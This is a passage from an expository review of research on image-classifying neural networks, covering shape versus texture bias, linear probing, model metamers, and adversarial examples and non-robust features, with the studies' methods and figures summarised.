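This can mislead anyone who uses the score to compare networks. Hermann and colleagues also trained an AlexNet without category labels, by teaching it to treat altered copies of a photograph as alike. It gave the shape answer for 12.6% of images, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary AlexNet, and the texture answer for 29.5%, compared with 41.2%. Its shape-bias score was almost the same, at 29.9% compared with 29.8%. When a ResNet-50 was trained to judge how far a picture had been rotated, the score rose from 21.9% to 32.3%, almost entirely because the network gave fewer texture answers.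 Its shape answers rose by less than one percentage point.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, make the same objection to the ratio and add one about the list of permitted answers. An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 labels, but the test counts only those in its own categories. If a network ranks rabbit, cat and dog highest, in that order, and "rabbit" is not on the list, the test records "cat". The convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues examined gave the shape's label for an average of 4% of images with all labels allowed and 20% with the short list. For texture, the averages were 21% and 30%.

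The short list therefore greatly exaggerates how often networks recognise a shape. It affects the ratio less, at least in ResNet-50, whose shape-bias score was 19% with all labels and 22% with the short list.

### Dominance, reliance and encoding

Even a perfect score would not show whether a network that answers "elephant" has registered the cat's outline. Suppose a network gives a category two points if the texture fits and one point if the outline fits, then picks the category with the most points. For the cat in elephant skin, "elephant" gets two points and "cat" gets one. Replacing the cat's outline with a dog's leaves the answer at "elephant", even though the network did register the cat's outline. Shown a plain black silhouette of the cat, it would answer "cat", because no other category would get a point.

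Suppose that in ordinary photographs the outline always identifies the object, but the texture does so only 60% of the time, because many objects have plain surfaces. The network classifies every intact photograph correctly, and still does so if a researcher removes all texture, but it can identify only 60% if the researcher removes the outlines instead. Its accuracy depends on shape, although it follows texture whenever the two conflict. The conflict test cannot reveal this, because its designers choose textures that networks recognise.

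Three questions therefore need separate answers:

- **Dominance:** which cue determines the answer when two cues disagree?
- **Reliance:** how much accuracy does the network lose on ordinary images when one cue is missing?
- **Encoding:** do the network's internal activations carry information about the cue at all?

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinctions in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. A network has to encode a cue for that cue to dominate its answers or for its accuracy to rely on it, but encoding the cue doesn't guarantee either.

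### Shape in networks that answer by texture

Hermann and colleagues tested directly whether networks encode shape and texture. They froze an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, showed them cue-conflict images, and trained linear probes on the activations. One probe predicted the shape category and another the texture category. With 16 categories, random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

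| Network | Probe for shape | Probe for texture | Network's own answers that named the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 80.9% | 16.3% |

Probes on the last convolutional stage of each network recovered the shape about four times as often as the networks named it. In AlexNet, shape was even easier to decode than texture. Much of the shape information is therefore still present at that stage, but probes on later layers did worse at shape, so some of it is lost before the output.

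A probe's success does not show that training put the information in the network. Hermann and Lampinen trained probes on an AlexNet with random weights, using pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. The probes identified the large letter with over 60% accuracy, where chance was about 4%. A probe's accuracy on a trained network is therefore more informative when compared with the accuracy on an untrained one.

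Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, made that comparison with a more demanding test. Their decoder had to draw the object's silhouette pixel by pixel from the frozen activations. To score each drawing, they divided the area it shared with the true silhouette by the total area the two covered together. For example, if two 100-pixel silhouettes share 90 pixels, they cover 110 in total, and the overlap is 82%. The score averaged this overlap with the same measure for the background.

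An untrained ResNet-50 scored 58.0 on average. One trained only to classify ImageNet photographs scored 79.8, and one trained end to end to draw silhouettes scored 82.2. Training on classification alone closed 90% of the gap between the untrained network and the one trained to draw silhouettes.

The result was much weaker on pictures with altered textures, where the ImageNet network scored 45.7 and a network trained on repainted images scored 60.3. The decoder had been trained on ordinary photographs, so part of the drop may be due to its poor performance on unfamiliar activations. Hermann and colleagues avoided this problem by training their probes on cue-conflict images, which may be why they found so much shape information. "Shape" was also defined differently in the two studies. One tested whether a decoder could recover the object's category and the other whether it could recover the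 outline, and a decoder could in principle get either right without the other.

Islam and colleagues also estimated how much of the network encodes each cue. They compared activations across pairs of pictures that shared only their shape or only their texture, because a unit that encodes shape should respond similarly to one object in two textures. They assigned 349 of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last stage to shape and 692 to texture. Training on repainted images changed the figures to 536 for shape and 477 for texture.

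These counts are more useful for comparing networks than as absolute amounts. The method gives every cue a positive share, however weak the correlations are. It assigned 276 units to shape even in a network designed to process only patches of nine by nine pixels, which are far too small to contain the outline of most objects.

A network may not use the shape information that probes find in it. Hermann and Lampinen studied more generally whether networks use the features that can be decoded from them, with a small network and strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string encoded an easy feature, which a single layer can compute. The other half encoded a difficult feature, which was present when exactly one of two conditions held. The difficult feature predicted the correct answer 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. They measured which features the network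 used, separately from which could be decoded, by testing it on strings in which only one feature was informative.

When the easy feature was useless, the network relied on the difficult one. Once the easy feature was right 80% of the time, the network preferred it, even though the difficult one was more reliable. A probe could recover the easy feature fairly accurately even when it was useless, but could reliably decode the difficult feature only when the network was using it. A successful probe is therefore stronger evidence that the network uses a property when that property is difficult to compute.

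Shape may well be easy to decode. In Hermann and Lampinen's synthetic pictures, probes could read shape from untrained networks more easily than texture. The decoding studies are good evidence that texture-following networks encode shape, but not that they use it.

### Textures that contain shapes

Besides being unlike the photographs on which the networks trained, the conflict images don't fully separate texture from shape and colour. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that a "texture" made from a crowd of chairs includes the legs and backs of chairs. When style transfer applies this texture to a boat, the resulting image contains pieces of chair contour and the chairs' colours. If the network answers "chair", it may be responding to the shape of those small pieces.

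Burgert and colleagues also object that style transfer fills the whole picture with texture, including the background, while the shape occupies only the middle. A network that adds up evidence from every position will therefore receive more evidence for the texture than for the shape. In a control experiment that fits this explanation, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures out in the outline of an object and placed them on a white background, and the networks' preference for texture became weaker. They consider these pictures harder to interpret, because the two cues are less clearly distinct.

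The third objection concerns the people. The icons they clicked on showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged unsure participants towards shape.

Kim and colleagues tested whether people can recognise the cues by asking 22 participants to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. Participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. They also agreed with one another less about texture than about shape, scoring 0.29 and 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. So people in the original experiment who answered "cat" instead of "elephant" may often have seen only a cat with an odd surface, rather than recognising both cues and choosing between them.

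Kim and colleagues looked for leakage in the networks' results by comparing accuracy across categories. A category's score on the texture cues was correlated with how well networks recognised it from a silhouette or a line drawing, which should not happen if the texture cues were free of shape. The shape cues were also impure, because networks' accuracy on them correlated mainly with accuracy on line drawings and not on silhouettes. The original test's shape score may therefore mostly reflect local edges.

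Kim and colleagues built a replacement, called REFINED-BIAS, that presents each cue alone. Its shape pictures are white contours on black, from ten categories with distinctive forms, such as hourglasses. Its texture pictures are rearranged patches from the inside of objects in ten other categories, such as strawberries. In a study, 66 participants recognised the shapes 99% of the time and the textures 87%.

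The score for each cue depends on where the correct label comes in the network's ranking of all its labels. First place earns 1, second place 1/2 and tenth place 1/10, and the researchers average these scores over the pictures. Unlike the shape-bias ratio, separate scores for the two cues distinguish a network that is poor at both from one that is good at both.

ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, whereas the conflict test had shown a clear lead for texture. This does not refute the earlier result, because REFINED-BIAS never puts the cues in conflict and takes them from different objects, so it cannot establish which one the network would follow. It shows that ResNet-50 can often name an object from its contours alone, so the network can use shape when there is no conflicting texture. The network limited to nine-pixel patches scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, as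 expected if the two kinds of picture isolate shape and texture as intended.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues turned from dominance to reliance. They took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and weakened one cue at a time:

- For overall shape, they cut the photograph into a grid of three by three squares and shuffled them.
- For local shape, they did the same with a grid of six by six.
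- For texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges.
- For colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people classified the pictures, each seeing only one version of any photograph. The buttons now had words instead of icons, and one read "not clear". The researchers tested a dozen networks on the same pictures. The table gives accuracy as a share of what each achieved on the original photographs.

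| Who classified | Overall shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

People and networks both lost the most accuracy when the small squares moved. The basic ResNet-50 lost far more than people did, but better training more than halved the difference. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, came very close to the human figures. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape.

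Removing one cue could understate a network's reliance on it if another cue is enough by itself, so the researchers also weakened two at once. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

Which features a network relies on depends on the images. A ResNet-50 relied more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, but it relied unusually little on local shape for some categories, including zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. It would therefore be as much of an overstatement to say that networks in general rely on shape as to say that they rely on texture.

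The main weakness is that the treatments differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture (fine detail) and shape (edge structure) survived each one. At settings similar to the experiment's, the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture measure intact, while shuffling the small squares left 18% of the shape measure. A network that relied equally on both cues would probably lose more from the shuffling. The shuffled squares also create false edges where they meet and mix pieces of object with pieces of background, so some of the loss may not come from missing shape.

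Jiang and colleagues tried to put the treatments on a common scale. They described each picture by a fixed set of measurements of its patterns at different scales and positions, with no neural network involved. They then calculated how far apart the 16 categories were in these measurements, relative to the spread within each category. Their index is the proportion of this separation that a treatment destroys:

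index = 1 − (separation after treatment / separation before)

If the ratio is 4 for the original photographs and 1 after blurring, the index is 0.75. By this measure, a blur and a distortion with the same index do equal damage to the information that distinguishes the categories.

Jiang and colleagues tested five convolutional networks and five vision transformers on 800 photographs chosen by the same procedure as before. They blurred the photographs to weaken texture, and warped them smoothly to weaken shape, as if each were printed on a stretched rubber sheet. At equal values of the index, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

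This reversal may not be due to the calibration, because the researchers had also changed the treatments. In a preliminary comparison that used one setting of each treatment and no matching, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy after the blur and 72% after the warp. Three of the other four convolutional networks also kept more accuracy after the warp than after the blur. ResNet-50's 64% for texture was not so different from the 80% that Burgert and colleagues reported, but its shape result was much higher, at 72% compared with 28% after the earlier shuffling.

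The blur is also less selective than the filter it replaced. At the setting used in the preliminary comparison, it reduced one measure of edge structure to 79% of its original value and another to 57%, so some of the accuracy that the networks lost to blurring may have depended on outlines. An equal index also does not guarantee equal damage for a network, which may use patterns that the fixed measurements miss.

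Jiang and colleagues used brain scans of eight people looking at ordinary photographs. They built models that predicted these brain responses from a network's activations, then gave the network blurred and warped versions of the photographs and checked how much the predictions worsened. Predictions from vision transformers worsened less than those from convolutional networks. This result concerns how stable the networks' activations are. It provides no evidence about whether human vision relies more on shape or on texture, because the people never saw the altered pictures.

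The two studies don't settle what convolutional networks rely on. To test directly how much the calibration matters, one could apply the index to the original filter and shuffled squares at several strengths, then retest the same networks. If shape still mattered more at equal damage, the disagreement would come from the choice of treatments. If the order reversed, much of the earlier result would be due to shuffling that was too strong.

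## Images a network cannot tell apart

A researcher building a cue-conflict image must choose which properties to swap. An algorithm can instead search for an image that produces the same response in a network as a given photograph, however different the two look. Such an image is called a *model metamer*, by analogy with colour metamers in human vision. The search does not favour shape, texture or any other property, so it can find swaps that nobody would have thought to try.

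### Making a model metamer

Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, made metamers for networks that process images and for others that process speech. A larger study followed in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023). The procedure has four steps:

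1. The researchers choose a photograph and a layer of the network, and record the activation of every unit in that layer. Call this list of numbers A.
2. They start a new image from random noise, run it through the network, and record the same layer's activations, A′.
3. They calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the mismatch between A and A′, and nudge all the pixels in the direction that reduces it fastest.
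4. They repeat this for 24,000 steps, halving the maximum step size after every 3,000.

This is gradient descent, the method that also trains networks, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The quantity to reduce is the loss:

loss = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If A is (3, 4) and A′ is (3, 3.5), the loss is 0.5 / 5, or 0.1.

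Suppose an image has two pixels, and the layer has one unit that adds them. The original image is (0.9, 0.1), so the unit's activation is 1. The starting noise is (0.5, 0.3), which gives 0.8. Raising either pixel has the same effect on the sum, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount and stops at (0.6, 0.4), where the sum matches the original. The pixels still differ by 0.2, as in the noise, rather than by 0.8, as in the original, because the unit does not respond to that difference. A metamer therefore combines the properties of the photograph that the layer responds to with whatever remains of the noise.

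Many networks set negative activations to zero, which makes the search harder. If the noise leaves a unit at zero, a small change to the pixels usually leaves it there, so the gradient doesn't indicate how to change them. Feather and colleagues avoided this by calculating the gradient at the chosen layer as if negative values could pass through.

In the 2023 study, each metamer had to pass two checks before people saw it. The network had to give it the same label as the photograph, and its activations had to match the photograph's more closely than chance would explain, judging by a million random pairs of training images. The researchers measured the match with two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio detects differences in scale that correlation misses. If every number in A′ were twice the one in A, the correlation would be perfect, but the error would be as large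 as the signal.

### What people see

The 2023 study used 22 people to test five standard image networks, and then 21 people to test five networks trained on larger collections of images. As in the cue-conflict experiment, participants saw a picture, followed by visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers did not ask whether the metamer looked the same as the photograph, because people can tell two pictures apart by differences that have nothing to do with naming the object. That question would therefore be an unfair test of a network trained only to name objects.

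Metamers from early layers look much like the original photograph, and people recognised them. People recognised fewer metamers from deeper layers, and their accuracy came close to chance (one in 16) at the last stages, although the networks classified these metamers as well as photographs. Most of the late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's answers to them showed no reliable pattern. The results for two speech networks were similar. Twenty listeners chose a word from 793 possibilities, and metamers from late stages sounded like noise.

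Feather and colleagues then tried several ways of making a network's metamers easier to recognise.

| Change to the network | Effect on people's recognition of its metamers |
|---|---|
| Training without category labels | better at middle stages in some networks, still poor at the last |
| Training on repainted images, which reduces texture bias | none |
| Smoothing activations before discarding some of them | much better at middle stages, little change at the last |
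| Adversarial training | better, but late metamers still harder than photographs |

The second row is relevant to the cue-conflict debate. A network that follows shape instead of texture can still respond identically to a photograph and an image that looks like noise, so a high shape-bias score does not mean that the network groups images as people do.

*Adversarial training* adds images with small alterations calculated to change the network's answer, and trains the network to label them correctly. Training with random alterations of the same size did much less to make a network's metamers recognisable. But a network's resistance to adversarial alterations did not predict how recognisable its metamers were. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally resistant, yet people recognised the metamers of one much more easily. Feather told the McGovern Institute that "we don't really know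 why" adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable.

The benefit of adversarial training also depends on how the images are found. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) searched for images that keep a single output unit, such as the one for "cup", near its original activation while changing the image's representation at an earlier stage as much as possible. Changing the pixels mainly affected brightness and contrast, while changing middle and late layers mainly affected texture and pose. When the search changed pixels, people recognised the images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 more easily than those from an ordinary one, but this advantage shrank when the search changed deeper layers.

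### Invariances that belong to one network

Recognising objects requires some invariance, for example to the angle from which a dog is seen. If late metamers reflected only the invariances that the task requires, other networks trained on the same task should recognise them too. Feather and colleagues tested this by showing each network's metamers to all the others. The other networks generally failed to recognise the late metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of the image networks, the other networks' average accuracy correlated at 0.94 with people's accuracy on the same metamers. The correlation for speech was 0.86.

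Much of the mismatch with people therefore comes from quirks of each network. But people might have such quirks too. A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2019 paper doubted that a metamer made for one person's brain would be recognisable to anyone else. Nobody can test this, because making the metamer would require access to all the relevant neurons and connections. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training greatly reduces the quirks, so a recognition system can do without many of them. This is a good reason to think they are avoidable, but it doesn't show how many such quirks people have.

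If each network discards different information, an image that matches the photograph's activations in several networks at once should keep more of the photograph. In the two-pixel example, suppose a second network has a unit that adds the first pixel to twice the second. The original image, (0.9, 0.1), gives this unit an activation of 1.1. Many images match the original in the first network because their pixels sum to 1, but only the original gives the right activation in both networks.

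Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried this with sets of three or four networks. The search used one network for ten steps, then moved on to the next. The resulting images were tested on about 25 other networks. For layers about 80% of the way through, average recognition was 42%, whereas in most previous experiments it had usually been below 20%. Sets of convolutional networks did well, unlike sets of ordinary vision transformers. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that the other networks often failed to recognise.

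Lukas and colleagues describe the convolutional networks' metamers as more human-like, but they ran no experiment with people. The correlation of 0.94 gives some support for using networks in place of human judges. However, it comes from metamers of single networks, and people might recognise the transformers' natural-looking images even if networks do not.

*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) used people's answers to guide its search. Eight participants looked at a fixed point while three pictures flashed up to one side, for a fifth of a second each. One of the first two was a photograph and the other was an altered version of it. The third repeated one of these, and participants said which. A program made the next alteration smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. The alterations followed directions, computed from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, that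 changed texture-like summaries of the network's first, middle or late layers.

People missed larger changes to the picture when the alteration followed first-layer features than when it followed later ones, even though a small step in these directions changes the network's activations. This is compatible with the finding that people recognise early-layer metamers best, because the two studies used different tests, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Feather and colleagues tested whether people can name pictures that produce matching activations in the network, whereas Kamao and colleagues tested whether people can distinguish pictures that produce different activations.

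The boundary in this experiment is the point where people are right 70.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Pictures at the boundary are therefore hard to tell apart, but they are not strict metamers. The result also applies only to texture-like summaries, and only when the pictures are seen briefly and away from the centre of view.

### Changing the picture behind a fixed answer

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, made images that look like a different object from the original but produce the same network output. They built an *invertible* network, which gives each image its own final state and can run backwards to recover the image. The first 1,000 numbers of the final state are the scores for the ImageNet categories. The rest, which they call nuisance variables, do not affect the classification.

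To make a metamer, the researchers took the scores from one image and the nuisance variables from another, then ran the network backwards. Suppose the images had only two pixels, the score was their sum, and the nuisance variable was the first pixel minus the second. The image (0.9, 0.1) has a sum of 1, and the image (0.2, 0.6) has a difference of −0.4. The only image with that sum and that difference is (0.3, 0.7). It gets the same score as the first image, but its second pixel is brighter than its first, as in the second image.

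In the real network, the new picture looked mostly like the image that supplied the nuisance variables, but all 1,000 probabilities matched those of the other image. The network had ordinary accuracy, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet compared with 24.7% for ResNet-50. Jacobsen and colleagues used gradient descent to produce nearly the same effect in ResNet-152, which is not invertible.

The swap goes undetected only if the readout is the list of scores. The nuisance variables differ between the two pictures and contain a lot of information about the category. When Jacobsen and colleagues trained a separate classifier on them, it did even better than the network's own scores. The network therefore encodes content that its scores don't depend on, as the toy network does with the shape of a striped figure.

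They trace the problem to the usual training loss. Write y for the correct label, x for the image, s for the scores and n for the nuisance variables. Because an invertible network loses nothing,

I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s)

The last term is the information the nuisance variables add about the label once the scores are known. The usual loss rewards only the first term on the right. If one cue is enough to predict the labels, the network gains little by using another. To demonstrate this, the researchers added a single pixel to pictures of handwritten digits, whose position identified the digit. A ResNet misclassified none of the pictures while the pixel was there and 74% of them once it was removed. An invertible network misclassified 57% without the pixel. When the researchers also trained it to keep information about the label out of the nuisance variables, this fell to 35%.

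In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen and other researchers found that adversarial training, which trains a network to resist small alterations to its input, can make this problem worse. The adversarially trained classifiers were more likely than ordinary ones to give the same label after a small change had turned the picture into something else. Adversarial training can thus make a network's metamers more recognisable and still leave it insensitive to changes that matter. A plausible reason is that it trains the network to give one label to every image within a certain distance of a training picture, including any that belong to another category.

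### What a complete match proves

Suppose two images produce exactly the same activation at every unit of a layer. Write f for everything the network does up to that layer, and g for everything it does afterwards. Then

if f(x) = f(x′), then g(f(x)) = g(f(x′))

The implication holds for any g, so no later layer can separate the images, even if the later layers are retrained. No probe on the layer where they match, or on a later one, can separate them either. A complete match is therefore the strongest form of undetected substitution inside a network.

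The argument requires that no path bypasses the layer. In a ResNet, each block adds its result to its input, which travels along a separate connection. If a layer inside the block contributes 3 for both images, but the separate connection carries 2 for one and 5 for the other, the sums are 5 and 8, and later layers can respond differently to the two images. Feather and colleagues therefore matched activations in such networks only at stages where the branches had joined.

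Earlier layers usually still distinguish the images. The match also concerns only one pair of images, so the layer may respond identically to a photograph of a dog and a patch of noise yet still separate dogs from cats in every ordinary photograph.

A complete match also doesn't determine what the shared state represents. Suppose a photograph of a dog and a noise-like metamer produce the same state, and the network answers "dog" both times. The network and its training are the same, so on most theories of content the state has the same content both times. That content could be "dog", which would make the state correct for the photograph and false for the noise, or it could be some pattern of edges and textures that both images contain, which would make the state correct for both.

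The network's final answer can be judged against the labels, and by that standard "dog" is false of the noise. An image classifier has to choose one of its labels, none of which means "noise", but that cannot fully explain the error. The speech networks had a "null" label as well as their 793 words, and they still gave noise-like metamers the original word.

Jacobsen and colleagues call a picture an *invariance-based adversarial example* if the network's state or answer stays the same while the verdict of an "oracle", such as a human judge, changes. Their definition thus uses the oracle as the standard for a mistake, which is reasonable for a classifier that is supposed to agree with people. Someone who rejected that standard could accept all their measurements and still deny that the network had made a mistake.

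### When the match is only close

Gradient descent brings A′ close to A but never makes them equal, so the argument from a complete match does not strictly apply to the metamers that Feather and colleagues made. Later layers can amplify a small difference. If one activation differs by 0.001 and each of the next ten layers doubles that difference, it grows to about 1, which may be enough to change the network's answer.

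The label check shows that the network's answer is unchanged, but its internal state may still differ. A probe trained on many photographs and their metamers might learn to separate them by the small errors left in the match. Comparison with random pairs is also a lenient test, because two random photographs usually have little in common. Another NeurIPS reviewer of the 2019 paper objected that some of its matches had a correlation of only 0.9, which leaves 19% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The reviewer asked how much of the result came from imperfect optimisation. In the 2023 study, correlations were typically close to 1, and small variations in the match did not predict how well people recognised the metamers. Poor matching is therefore unlikely to explain why metamers from late layers look like noise.

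Other searches allow larger differences. In one test by Tausani and colleagues, the target unit's activation was on average 34% lower for the new images than for the original. They also matched only one unit, so the rest of the layer could vary. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) reports medical images with very different content but very similar representations, and illustrates the similarity along the six directions in which representations vary most. Representations that agree in those six directions could still differ in the others.

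*Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) describes pairs of visibly different images that preprocessing makes identical before they reach a working model that answers questions about pictures. The correct answers for the two images differ, so the model cannot reliably get both right.

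## Changes people cannot see that networks can

A network can respond in the same way to a photograph and to a metamer that looks like noise to people. It can also respond differently to two pictures that look the same to people. A researcher can change the pixels in a photograph of a dog so slightly that nobody notices, and a network that labeled the original "dog" will label the altered picture "cat". Researchers call the altered picture an *adversarial example* and the alteration an *adversarial perturbation*. This raises the question of what the network has registered that people miss.

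### How small changes add up

Imagine a network with no hidden layers that looks at photographs of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixels:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

The network answers "dog" when the score is above zero and "cat" when it is below. Suppose every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, and a photograph of a dog scores 1.5. The researcher darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. Together, the 10,000 changes lower it by 2, to −0.5, so the network answers "cat".

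Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets darker or brighter, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically changes by √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02. A perturbation whose changes all push the score in the same direction has 100 times that effect.

Over very small changes to its input, a deep network behaves roughly like a single weighted sum. The researcher can therefore find a perturbation by gradient descent on the pixels, as for a model metamer, often in 100 steps. A limit, usually written ε, keeps every pixel close to its original value, commonly within 4 brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

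### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Many researchers regarded adversarial examples as aberrations, caused by the huge number of possible images or by chance patterns in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this view in four steps:

1. They trained a classifier in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.
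2. For each training photograph, they picked a category at random and perturbed the photograph until the classifier gave that category as its answer.
3. They changed the label to match, so a picture that still looked like a frog might now have the label "dog".
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In another version, a fixed rule chose the new category, for example labeling every dog "frog" and every frog "horse". The table gives the accuracy on ordinary photographs for CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

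| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random category | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a category set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The 63.3% result is surprising because about nine in ten of the pictures labelled "dog" in the random version show something else, such as a frog or a truck. The only thing the pictures with that label share is a perturbation that made the first network classify them as dogs. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of that network, learning to recognise those quirks would not have helped the new network with ordinary photographs. The new network classified most ordinary photographs correctly, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also predict the category in those photographs.

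The new network learned indirectly from correct labels, because the first network had trained on them, but the first network's knowledge could reach it only through the altered pictures and their labels. A perturbation might also make a frog look very slightly more like a dog. Ilyas and colleagues cite an estimate by Gabriel Goh that this effect could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. It cannot explain the fixed-rule result. The visible objects also predicted the training labels in that version, so a network that relied on them would label ordinary dogs as frogs, yet the new network picked up the hidden patterns.

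Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns *non-robust features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two categories, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an adversary chooses the most damaging permitted perturbation for each image. For example, a feature with an average of 0.8 is robust if the adversary can lower that average only to 0.5. If the adversary can lower it to −1.2, the feature is non-robust, because it then points to the wrong category on average.

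In a companion experiment, the researchers tried to remove non-robust features from the training pictures. They made a model metamer of each photograph, matched at the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network, but started the search from an unrelated photograph instead of noise. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was fairly accurate and resisted perturbations. When they used a standard network to make the pictures, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance to perturbations.

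### Replications and exceptions

The results have held up well. Commentators replicated and expanded on them, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) report in *Discussion and Author Responses*. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy for the random version and 33.4% for the fixed rule.

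In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random version with five kinds of medical image. The new networks beat chance on all five, and on tissue slides, for example, they were right 59% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Mouton and colleagues also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which discourages a network from using non-robust features. They tested both kinds of network on the original images and on versions with blur, noise, compression and other corruptions.

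| Training | Tissue slides, original | Tissue slides, corrupted | Retinal scans, original | Retinal scans, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the original images by 10–12 percentage points in these two collections. This suggests that ordinary networks benefit from non-robust features on unaltered images, although adversarial training may change other things as well. The benefit disappears when the images are of poorer quality. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that standard networks do worse than adversarially trained ones even on some unmodified test photographs, and attributes this to misleading non-robust features.

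Some adversarial examples do not depend on such features. Preetum Nakkiran built perturbations that fool one network but not others trained in the same way, and a network trained on the perturbed images learns little about ordinary images. Crawford and colleagues call such perturbations *adversarial bugs*. To find out how common these bugs are, they trained four more copies of the network from different random starting weights and measured how much each perturbation changed the copies' average output. On their scale, 0 means that the copies did not respond, and 1 means that they responded as if an ordinary image from the new category had replaced the original.

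About 40% of the successful perturbations scored below 0.1 when the limit was 3 brightness levels, but only 0.2% did when the limit was 8. Very small perturbations therefore often exploit a weakness of one particular network, while larger ones nearly always change something that its copies also respond to.

Crawford and colleagues also altered the pictures slightly by flipping, cropping, rotating and recolouring them, as they had during training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their new label 95% of the time, but 86% of the pictures built to fool only one network went back to the correct label. A researcher who uses a perturbation as a substitution test should run both checks, because a swap that works only on one network and one exact version of a picture may not correspond to any property of the images.

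### What the pattern stands for

Suppose a perturbation passes both checks and changes a network's answer for a frog to "dog". Ilyas and colleagues would say that the network has responded to a real regularity that people don't notice. They argue that, for a classifier, a tail or ears are no more natural than any other equally predictive feature. Similarly, many birds have a fourth type of cone and can see real colour differences in plumage that are invisible to people.

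Buckner suggests another possibility in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), that some of the patterns are *artefacts*, which are systematic patterns produced by the way an instrument processes a signal. For example, when engineers approximate a step in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the step, however many waves they add. The overshoot reliably marks where the step is, but the original signal never reaches that height. Such a pattern can be useful for prediction and still mislead anyone who takes it for part of the signal.

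A camera can also leave artefacts in a picture. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagine a network that has to tell pets from wild animals. Owners usually photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. The network could therefore do well by detecting camera artefacts. These artefacts predict the label, so they count as a useful feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, even though they are not a property of the animal.

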